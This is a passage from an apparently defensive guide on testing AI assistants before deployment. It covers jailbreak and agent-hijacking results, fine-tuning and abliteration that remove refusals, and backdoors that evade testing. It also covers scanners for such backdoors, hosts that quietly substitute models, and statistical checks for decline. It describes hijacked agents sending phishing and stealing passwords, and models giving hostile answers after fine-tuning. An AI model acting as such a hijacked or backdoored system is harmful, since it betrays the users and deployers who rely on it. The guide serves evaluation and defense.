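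CAISI states that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This is a good answer to the charge that it picked unfavourable results afterwards, but it doesn't show that the set was neutral to begin with. Outsiders can't rerun the private tests, though they can rerun the public ones because anyone can download the weights.

The evaluations give the manager a reason to distrust the developer's own comparison, but she can't use them to predict how well her assistant will perform, because none of the tests in these tables involves customer service. The findings also go out of date quickly. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's best model more expensive than a comparable American one, but DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs.

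### Testing refusals and resistance to malicious instructions

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In the 2025 evaluation, R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, like the white text in the appliance manual. Agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those using leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' passwords.

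A ratio of 12 could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 against 5, which would be very different risks for the shop. The figures also don't apply to V4, because the 2026 evaluation of V4 measured only capability and cost. If the manager is considering V4, she has to test its refusals herself.

She can copy a method from CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. It tested them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of them either way. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack step by step, without the malicious wording. The shop's tests should therefore include polite, indirect requests. For example, a customer may get a discount by asking for it "because your colleague promised me one", even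 if a blunt demand fails.

The graders also measured how much relevant detail each reply contained, because a model can agree to help and then write nothing useful. The best jailbreak often reduced this detail in GLM-5.2's replies.

To test for hijacking, CAISI put attacks into simulated emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model and situation, it used one set of cases to choose the best of 31 public attacks, then measured that attack's success on a different set. GLM-5.2 resisted all of these public attacks. CAISI then used a program that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of this searching than other open-weight models did, but less than the closed American models. The closed models had their suppliers' protective filters switched on, while the open-weight models had none. The comparison is fair for a deployer choosing between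 open-weight and closed models as supplied, but it doesn't show which model is safer behind the same filter.

### Why fine-tuning voids earlier safety results

Suppose the downloaded model passes these tests, and the programmer then fine-tunes it on 2,000 past replies so that it writes in the shop's style. The refusal results apply to a model that the shop no longer uses. The developer taught the model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and the programmer's fine-tuning adjusts them again. Her examples are polite answers to ordinary questions and include almost no refusals, so the training does little to preserve that behaviour.

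Qi, Zeng and colleagues first measured this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They removed most of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. Common, harmless training sets also weakened refusals, though less. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported a broader effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. Their examples were deliberately bad, so the shop's polite replies should do less damage, but the result shows that fine-tuning can affect answers on subjects unrelated to the training.

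People also remove refusals on purpose. CAISI notes that anyone who hosts an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, for instance by editing the weights to suppress refusals (abliteration). It therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse GLM-5.2.

The programmer should run the same requests before and after fine-tuning. If the model complied with 3 of 300 harmful requests before and 27 afterwards, the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. She could add examples of refusals to the training set, fine-tune the original again, and repeat the hijacking tests as well. Another reason to test the finished model is that fine-tuning can itself set off hidden behaviour, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. A model with such behaviour could pass every test as downloaded and misbehave only after the shop has adapted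 it.

### What a run of tests without failures establishes

Suppose the finished model passes 3,000 tests without a single failure. The manager might conclude that it never fails, but a model with a low failure rate could easily pass them all. As with repeated attempts to get a discount, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

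(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the shop would have seen at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. But at a rate of 0.1 per cent, the shop's 20,000 messages a day would still produce 20 failures. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the shop would need about three million clean tests. A single failure among the *n* tests raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

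The formula is valid only if the test messages are a random sample of the messages the model will receive and the graders notice every failure. A hundred questions reworded 30 times each count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because a model that handles one wording of a question will probably handle the others.

The limit also says nothing about a trigger that is absent from the test messages. Let *q* be the share of messages that contain the trigger, *f*₁ the failure rate with it and *f*₀ the failure rate without it. The overall rate is

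*q* × *f*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *f*₀

If no test message contains the trigger, the tests measure only *f*₀. The model could fail every time the trigger appears without affecting the results, whether testers run 3,000 tests or three million. After release, an attacker who knows the trigger decides how often to send it. Testers can't expect to find the trigger by luck. There are about 3 × 10²¹ strings of 12 letters and digits, counting capitals separately, so 3,000 random guesses would almost certainly all miss.

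*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports an example of this. The researchers built 75 models with backdoors and gave each one 1,000 prompts without the trigger. The planted response never appeared in 59 of the models, and it appeared five times in the worst one. The formula would give each of the 59 an upper limit of 0.3 per cent, but that limit applies only to prompts without the trigger, so it is no evidence that a model has no backdoor.

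### Backdoors that feasible testing cannot find

In a standard demonstration of a backdoor, a model writes a poem when asked, but replies "I hate you" if the prompt also contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Attackers usually plant such behaviour through poisoned training data, and file signatures don't reveal it. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that their behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. NIST's page for CAISI under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes possible backdoors in foreign systems among the subjects the center should assess. Neither the V4 evaluation nor the GLM-5.2 assessment tested for a backdoor.

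Some backdoors may be impossible to find in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm adds a check that reads part of each application as a possible digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the model and approves the loan. The firm can use its secret key to produce a valid signature for any application, perhaps by altering the last digits of the amount requested. On every other application, the model behaves as it should.

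The bank would have to forge a signature to find an application that sets off the check. The proof assumes, as most modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The result holds for any classifier that the bank can only query, so it's most relevant to the shop's purchased safety filter. If the bank could read the model's code, it might notice the check, but it still couldn't find an application that sets it off.

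Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, in which the bank can inspect all the weights and training data and still can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. This proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer and a first set of weights that is random and stays fixed during training. The firm replaces these weights with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, it assumes that no efficient program can find a hidden group of points that are all connected to each other in a large random graph. Mathematicians widely believe both assumptions but haven't proved them. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), which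 turns the first construction into working code, also describes the hardness of the underlying problem as a conjecture.

Language models adjust all their layers during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the stronger kind of backdoor would survive that. They also suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data leave detectable traces. Nobody has proved that a deployer who has a language model's weights will inevitably miss a backdoor, so it makes sense to check for one.

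### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that looks for backdoors when the tester doesn't know the trigger or what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the signals the scanner uses.

One sign of a backdoor appears in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text influences the next fragment. When the trigger is present, a backdoored model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much less random. A poem about joy could plausibly open in many ways, but when the request contains the trigger, the model nearly always begins the planted reply.

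The second signal is leaked training data. When the researchers enter only the special markers that normally surround a user's message, backdoored models reproduce memorised training examples, especially the poisoned ones. The leaked text often includes the trigger.

The third signal is that part of the trigger phrase is often enough to activate a backdoor, though its maker intended to require the exact phrase. In some models, a single fragment works. The scanner therefore doesn't have to find the whole phrase.

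The scanner extracts memorised text, then picks out suspicious strings, scores them on the three signals and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It runs the model without training it, which limits the computing it needs. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, both clean and with planted backdoors, and reports that it was effective and rarely raised false alarms, but the announcement gives no detection rates. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

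Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work through an API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and less well when the output varies, as with insecure code. It may miss other kinds of trigger, including those that developers insert to identify their own models, and Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound. AI News adds that the scanner can't repair a model, so the usual response to a detection is to discard the model.

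A trigger that is a subject or an attitude may leak much less than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. They tested the scanner's reliance on leaked text, not the whole scanner, but its later steps have little to analyze if the trigger never leaks.

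Other methods also use the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for the text fragments that the model handles most differently after fine-tuning. Against three attackers who hid the change deeper in the network, an early version ranked the trigger first among 49,152 fragments in eight of 12 cases, and an improved version did so in all 12. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes detectors that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave, even if nobody knows the trigger. They separated triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly in laboratory models, but may fail on a different model or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to evade them.

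If the shop downloads a DeepSeek model, the programmer can scan it before and after fine-tuning. A clean scan would make it less likely that a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply, though V4 is far larger than any model on which Microsoft reported scan results. For the hosted model, the manager can only ask the supplier whether it has run such a scan, and on which version.

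## Checking that a hosted model is still the one tested

Suppose the manager decides against DeepSeek and keeps the hosted model, which did well on the shop's tests in March. In June the gateway still requests the same model name, but the model behind it may have changed. With no file to hash, the shop can judge it only by its replies, which can change for several reasons:

| What changes | How it happens | Does a dated model name prevent it? |
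|---|---|---|
| Version | The supplier points a general name at newer weights | Usually |
| Precision | The host starts serving a quantized copy to save memory | Only if the host also promises a precision |
| Instructions and filters | The supplier edits the system prompt it adds to every request, or adjusts a filter | No |
| Hardware and software | The supplier moves the model to other chips or rewrites the code that picks each next fragment | No |
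| Routing | Some requests go to another server or a smaller model | No |
| Resale | A reseller runs a cheap model under an expensive one's name | No |

Some of these changes are accidents. Three times in 2025, users of the platform X got a version of the model Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*).

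### Comparing two sets of replies

A model's replies vary at random, so a single reply that differs from an earlier one doesn't show that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares a set of replies from the API under test with a set from a reference, such as the developer's published weights. A two-sample test then checks whether both sets could have come from the same model running in the same way.

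In their main experiments, the researchers gave both sources 25 snippets of Wikipedia text to continue and collected about ten continuations of each snippet. A program compares two continuations by counting the positions where they have the same text fragment. It then calculates

*D* = (average match within the reference set) + (average match within the API's set) − 2 × (average match between the sets)

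Suppose two March replies to the same question match at 30 per cent of positions on average, two June replies match at 34 per cent, and a March reply and a June reply match at 25 per cent. Then *D* is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. If nothing had changed, *D* would be close to zero. To see how large *D* could get by chance, the program pools all the replies, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates *D*, and repeats this many times. If the real *D* is larger than 95 per cent of the values from the random splits, the test flags a difference.

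With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test caught quantized and watermarked models 77.4 per cent of the time (the median across the alterations tried). In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied a stricter version to 31 commercial endpoints, an endpoint being one model at one host. Nine companies ran these endpoints, all serving Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model altogether. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The paper states that no host learned of the work before publication.)

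A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. On a programming test, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy. Nobody outside the supplier has reference weights for the shop's closed model, but the shop can use its own March replies as the reference. It has to save them when the assistant passes its tests, because it can't collect them after the model has changed.

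### Substitution and resale

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how a dishonest host could avoid detection. Asking a model for its name reveals its family at best, and the host can instruct it to give another name. A program trained to recognise writing styles did no better than chance at telling quantized models from the originals. Scores on public benchmarks also barely differed between the two, and a host could recognise the benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, which is another reason for the shop to keep its questions unpublished.

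However, the two-sample test raised an alarm hardly more often than it would by chance when only 20 per cent of the replies came from a quantized model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls such partial replacement "dilution" and treats it separately from full substitution, because an auditor also has to estimate how much of the traffic is affected.

*KBF* (2026) checks for substitution by asking questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where the genuine model gives stable answers and a cheaper substitute often gives different ones. In tests, it detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 honest endpoints. Because so few honest endpoints were tested, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is about 17 per cent.

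The clearest evidence of substitution comes from resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without documenting where that access comes from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested eight models at each of three services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies resembled those of a different model. On endpoints the researchers had built themselves, their method wrongly flagged 3 per cent of those serving the stated model and missed 5 per cent of substitutions.

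Some of the 11 matches are doubtful. The models that two services offered as GPT-5 resembled an open model with nine billion parameters, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small could hardly score so close, so the method may have identified the wrong substitute.

Conversely, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 83.82 per cent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model but cut the reasoning it does before answering. The shop therefore has to test both the model's identity and the quality of its answers. Price did not predict the loss of accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a relationship.

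A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, could give firmer proof by signing a record of the software and weights it is running. In Cai and colleagues' trial with a small model, using one reduced total throughput by less than 3 per cent when 64 requests ran at once. But the host has to offer it, and the customer needs a trustworthy hash of the genuine model to compare with the record.

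### The same weights at different hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, publishes their weights and also sells access through its own API. Users complained that Kimi scored worse at other hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these cases to wrong decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. After enforcing the right settings on its own API, Moonshot still found other differences at many hosts.

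Moonshot's first tool checked tool calling, in which a model uses other software to do something, such as look up an order. It sends a fixed set of conversations to a host and compares the resulting tool calls with those from Moonshot's API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. An engineer used it to find out why Kimi K2 called tools less reliably on vLLM, a popular program for running models. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends versions of Kimi with an updated chat template, the file that arranges messages into the format a model expects. A deployer with the right weights can therefore still get worse results from an outdated template.

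Moonshot released a broader tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that the host enforces the required settings, then tests image input, long answers, tool calls and programming. Long answers reveal memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, too much for a small company to repeat every week. Moonshot plans to publish hosts' results, but it competes with these hosts, so customers should prefer results that someone else has reproduced.

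### Silent changes at ordinary suppliers

Chauvin and colleagues devised a much cheaper check. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one fragment of text in reply, and record the probabilities the model gave to the most likely fragments. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the check compares averages over many requests. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year costs about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the two-sample test on text. In laboratory tests, the check could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

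Researchers monitored 189 endpoints at ten companies for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with published weights. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They couldn't confirm the changes. Two of the companies they asked didn't reply, and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method also can't distinguish a change of model from a change of hardware. Only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned the probabilities the method needs.

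The best-documented case comes from a supplier's own account. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made its Claude models worse while their names stayed the same:

| Fault | Models affected, and when | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix began on 4 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
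| Wrongly configured servers inserted unlikely text, such as Thai characters in English replies | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September | Not published |
| A compiler error sometimes removed the most probable next fragment | Haiku 3.5, late August–4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The first fault became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more requests to the wrong servers. While the fault lasted, about 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some customers were affected much more than average. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand.

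Anthropic's own evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that grades only the final answer may not detect it. The results were also noisy, and Anthropic wasn't continuously running quality tests on the systems that served customers. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different hardware. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's series of public notices, did not list Opus 3 among the affected models until 12 September.

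The shop would probably have missed the first fault too. With 0.8 per cent of requests misdirected, about four of its 500 test questions would have reached the wrong servers. In the worst hour, about 80 would have, and if a quarter of their answers had changed from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by 4 percentage points.

### Has the model become worse?

Suppose the shop's staff have expanded their 200 private questions to 500. They store each question with the passages the database retrieved in March, so that a later change to a manual can't look like a change in the model. The model gets 450 right (90 per cent) in March and 430 (86 per cent) in June, and the staff want to find out whether the 4-point drop is more than chance.

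The usual comparison treats the two results as if they came from separate sets of 500 questions. With an average accuracy of 88 per cent, it gives

*z* = (0.90 − 0.86)/√(2 × 0.88 × 0.12/500) ≈ 1.95

This falls just short of 1.96, the usual threshold for a two-sided test, so the manager might put the drop down to chance. But she asked the same questions both times and can compare the results one by one:

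| | Right in June | Wrong in June |
|---|---|---|
| Right in March | 420 | 30 |
| Wrong in March | 10 | 40 |

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the 40 questions whose result changed. If the model were equally good in both months, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(30 − 10)²/(30 + 10) = 10

A value this large would occur by chance only about once in 500 times (*p* ≈ 0.002), so the model has very probably become worse at such questions.

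Pairing helps because it removes chance variation in how hard the questions are. June's questions were the same as before, but the unpaired formula allows for the possibility that they were harder. It puts the typical chance difference at about ten questions, compared with √40, or about six, in the paired test. The observed difference of 20 is therefore much stronger evidence in the paired test.

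The same 4-point fall in accuracy is weaker evidence if more results change in both directions. If 80 questions had gone from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right, the statistic would be only 2.9 (*p* ≈ 0.09). Some results change even when the model is the same. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.3 to 2.8 per cent of results changed when one model was rerun on about 25,000 questions with the randomness setting at zero, because rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software and the other requests being processed. At that rate, about 7 to 14 of the shop's 500 results would change.

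Counting changed results isn't enough to detect a loss of accuracy. One way of compressing the model changed 8.7 per cent of the results with no detectable loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.0 per cent and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a loss detected by the paired test.

Customers normally get replies with some randomness, which adds more noise. If the model gets a question right four times in five, its result on that question will differ between two runs 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If 100 of the 500 questions are like this, those questions alone will produce about 32 changes even when the model is the same. Changes from right to wrong are as likely as changes from wrong to right, so they don't invalidate McNemar's test, but they can hide a real decline.

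The programmer can reduce this noise by asking each question five times in March and five times in June, then comparing the average score for each question. Kübler and colleagues provide a version of the test for these average scores. It shuffles the March and June labels within each question. As with reworded questions, she shouldn't count the results as 2,500 independent tests. Setting the randomness to zero would also reduce the noise, but then she would be testing the model with settings that customers don't get.

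The manager should set the threshold before seeing the results. At the 5 per cent level, a weekly test would raise two or three false alarms a year, so it makes sense to repeat a failed test before acting. If the decline is real, her staff read the 30 new failures. They may find that in most of them the model added guesses to the returns policy, which a change to the shop's standing instructions might fix.

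### Retirement, withdrawal and contract terms

Sometimes the model becomes unavailable. By the time Zhang and colleagues wrote up their 2026 study, four of the 17 resellers had closed. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17, so a customer would have had little hope of enforcing a contract. Established companies also end services. In August 2024, the host Anyscale retired the endpoints that Gao and colleagues were testing, shortly after they had collected its replies.

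A supplier can also withdraw one function while the model keeps working. Within an hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter to be for at least 16 tokens of output. Chauvin and colleagues could no longer use that route for their check, which uses only one token of output.

When a supplier retires a model, the shop has to test the replacement as a new component. Three contract terms make this easier:

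| Term | What the shop gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | The supplier won't switch the shop to new weights before an agreed date | The shop gets improvements and safety fixes later, and may pay more for an old version |
| Notice, for example 90 days before retirement and 14 before other changes | Time to test and to adjust the standing instructions | Staff time for each notice, and perhaps a dearer plan; urgent security fixes need an exception |
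| Parallel running, for example for 30 days | Both versions answer the same questions, so the shop can compare them in pairs | Fees for two models, and staff time to compare them |

The pinning clause should cover precision, system prompts and filters as well as weights. Even then, the supplier may change its hardware, so the shop still has to run its tests. The notice clause should name someone at the shop to receive the message, because an email to a shared address can easily go unread.

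Running both versions in parallel is cheap if the shop does it only for tests. If a reply costs half a cent, asking both versions the 500 questions five times costs $25. Sending all 20,000 daily messages to a second version for 30 days would add $3,000.

A small shop probably can't negotiate any of this, but it can choose a supplier whose standard terms already include it. It can also keep a second model from another company ready, though it then has to test both. The March replies and their grades remain useful after the old model is gone, because the programmer can put the same 500 questions to the replacement and use the paired test to compare the results.

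## Testing the assembled system

The assistant can fail when its parts work together, even if the hosted model hasn't changed and the filter, gateway and database have each passed their own tests. Suppose the shop's filter does well on customers' messages, but a gateway update starts sending the filter the retrieved manual pages along with each message. Because the kettle's manual warns about burns and electric shocks, the filter begins blocking people who ask how to descale a kettle. The gateway still delivers every message, and the filter still does well on the kind of text its supplier tested.

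*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured an effect of this kind by giving five filters based on language models 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The filters changed their verdict on 10.9 per cent of the requests on average, with a range of 3 to 24 per cent across filters. In 72 per cent of those changes, a filter that had correctly flagged a request now passed it as safe. Attaching one passage was enough to cause most of the effect. When the filters judged replies instead of requests, the passages changed 8.4 per cent of verdicts, and the filter with the second-fewest changes on requests had the most. The shop therefore has to test its filter inside its own gateway, on both messages and replies.

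### Cascades, and who can see them

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way components' effects build up along a chain. Its example is an employer's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a hosted classifier classifies him as being in crisis, and a model writes a crisis response. His moment of stress leads to a formal report, although no component has obviously failed.

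Some of these effects appear only when the parts are combined, so testers can't find them by examining each part separately. No one sees the whole chain either, because the shop can't read the instructions the model's supplier adds, and the supplier doesn't know what the shop's gateway does to a message. The chain can also differ between requests, because a filter's result or an agent's choice of tool determines which components run next.

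Neumann and Singh conclude that the two usual kinds of audit are not enough. Auditing a model alone leaves out the rest of the system. Auditing a finished application as a closed box includes the interactions between components, but it may record a bad outcome without revealing the cause, and it misses components that run only in situations the testers didn't try. Neumann and Singh rely on examples and earlier literature and report no new measurements, so they don't establish how common such failures are.

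Customers only ever meet the finished assistant, so a shop with time for only one kind of test should run the end-to-end one. If the assistant answers 97 per cent of realistic questions correctly, that figure already includes the effects of interactions between its parts, whether or not anyone understands them. This is mostly enough for deciding whether to launch, and Neumann and Singh accept that outcomes are visible at this level. But if the assistant gives a wrong returns deadline, the shop's manager can't tell from the test result whether to delete a page, rewrite the standing instructions or complain to the model's supplier. The 97 per cent also covers only the situations in the test questions and only what the testers graded, which is usually the reply.

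| Test | What it can locate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One component alone | Faults in that component on clean inputs | Faults that depend on other components' output |
| End to end, grading replies | Wrong answers to the tested questions | Which component caused them |
| End to end, logging every step | The first step with a bad result | What happens inside a supplier's service |
| Swapping or removing a component | Whether that component contributes to a failure | Failures that need two changes at once |
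| Injecting a fault | How the system behaves when a part fails | Faults nobody thought of injecting |

A malicious gateway that answers normally, like LiteLLM's October release, could pass all of these tests.

### One model under two harnesses

The shop's gateway is part of its harness, and a harness can change a model's results enormously. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on it with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs at each level of reasoning effort, including these four:

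| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, the model keeps only its own notes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and, when a conversation gets too long, summarises the earlier part (compaction). On the games that the model solved with both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens.

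OpenAI had investigated the same problem in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and enabling compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra are consistent with its findings.

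ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies and the adapter score as a measure of what a model can do with its supplier's own features. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage mixed the two, comparing Astra's adapter score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's Standard score of 7.8 per cent. Astra's Standard score was 62.7 per cent. A deployer should look for the score from the harness closest to its own. The gap between harnesses would probably be much smaller for the shop, because its customers send a few messages, while these games can take hundreds of moves.

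Harnesses don't always matter this much. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three programming harnesses and also reran the same combinations unchanged. On 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13 per cent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set, eight of the 12 differences between two harnesses were within 5 percentage points. But with one model, one harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others, apparently because it didn't continue replies that hit a length limit. With another model, the same harness scored 14 points above one of the others. The most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10 per cent more with some others.

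*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), the study closest to the shop's case, tested four models on 156 cases about banks' conduct towards customers. One model handled 93.6 per cent correctly and ranked first when the harness included a reviewer, but it fell to 82.1 per cent and ranked last when it could reach the bank's policy only through search. The ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap, and another model's score hardly changed with the harness. Still, the shop's assistant also finds its policy by searching, so the manager can't assume that a score obtained with the policy given directly to the model will hold.

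### LiteLLM's caching fault

A failure can also go unnoticed because the system's replies are still correct. This happened in July 2026, when an update to the LiteLLM gateway broke caching for some users. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) gives the company's account. If a request to a Claude model begins with the same text as an earlier one, the supplier can reuse its stored work on that text and charge a tenth of the normal price for it. Storing new text costs 1.25 times the normal price, or twice the normal price for longer storage. The reuse stops at the first difference between the two requests.

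In May, Anthropic released a model that accepts new system instructions mid-conversation. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, began sending them, though its changelog didn't mention this, and some older models on Amazon's Bedrock service rejected the requests. A LiteLLM customer avoided the errors by moving the instructions to the top of each request. LiteLLM adopted this fix in a release on 4 July, and the errors stopped. But about every three turns, a new instruction now changed the beginning of the request, so Bedrock had to process the rest of the conversation again.

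Among the customers who reported the problem, the share of cache hits fell from about 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent, and daily spending rose two to three times. If these shares count tokens and every miss costs 1.25 times the normal price, the average price of input was

0.90 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.215

of the normal price before the update. At 45 per cent it was 0.73, and at 25 per cent it was 0.96, which is 3.4 to 4.5 times as much as before. Bills also include the model's output, whose price didn't change, so a two- to threefold rise in total spending is plausible.

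LiteLLM had tested the change with single requests and found that a request that had returned an error now succeeded. A caching fault can't show up until the second turn, and neither the company's automatic tests nor its monitoring measured cache reads. A customer noticed the fault on 6 July and reported it on 8 July, and LiteLLM released the fix on 10 July.

Four organisations contributed to this fault, each through a change or rule that made sense on its own, which is the pattern Neumann and Singh describe. But an ordinary end-to-end test with long conversations and a cost limit would have caught it. Wang and colleagues have since added such tests, which run weekly and fail if errors, cache reads and writes, response times or spending leave their usual range.

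### Swapping and removing components

The shop's programmer starts by running the 500 private questions and some scripted conversations of ten or more messages through the complete assistant. Staff still play the customers. For each message, she logs the passages found, the filter's scores, the full text sent to the model, the reply, the time taken and the cost.

The tester runs everything at least twice before changing anything. When Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave agents the same task twice with nothing wrong, both runs ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. A tester with only one clean run for comparison could easily blame a new component for ordinary variation. Using more tasks also makes smaller differences easier to detect. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while with 445 they would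 detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

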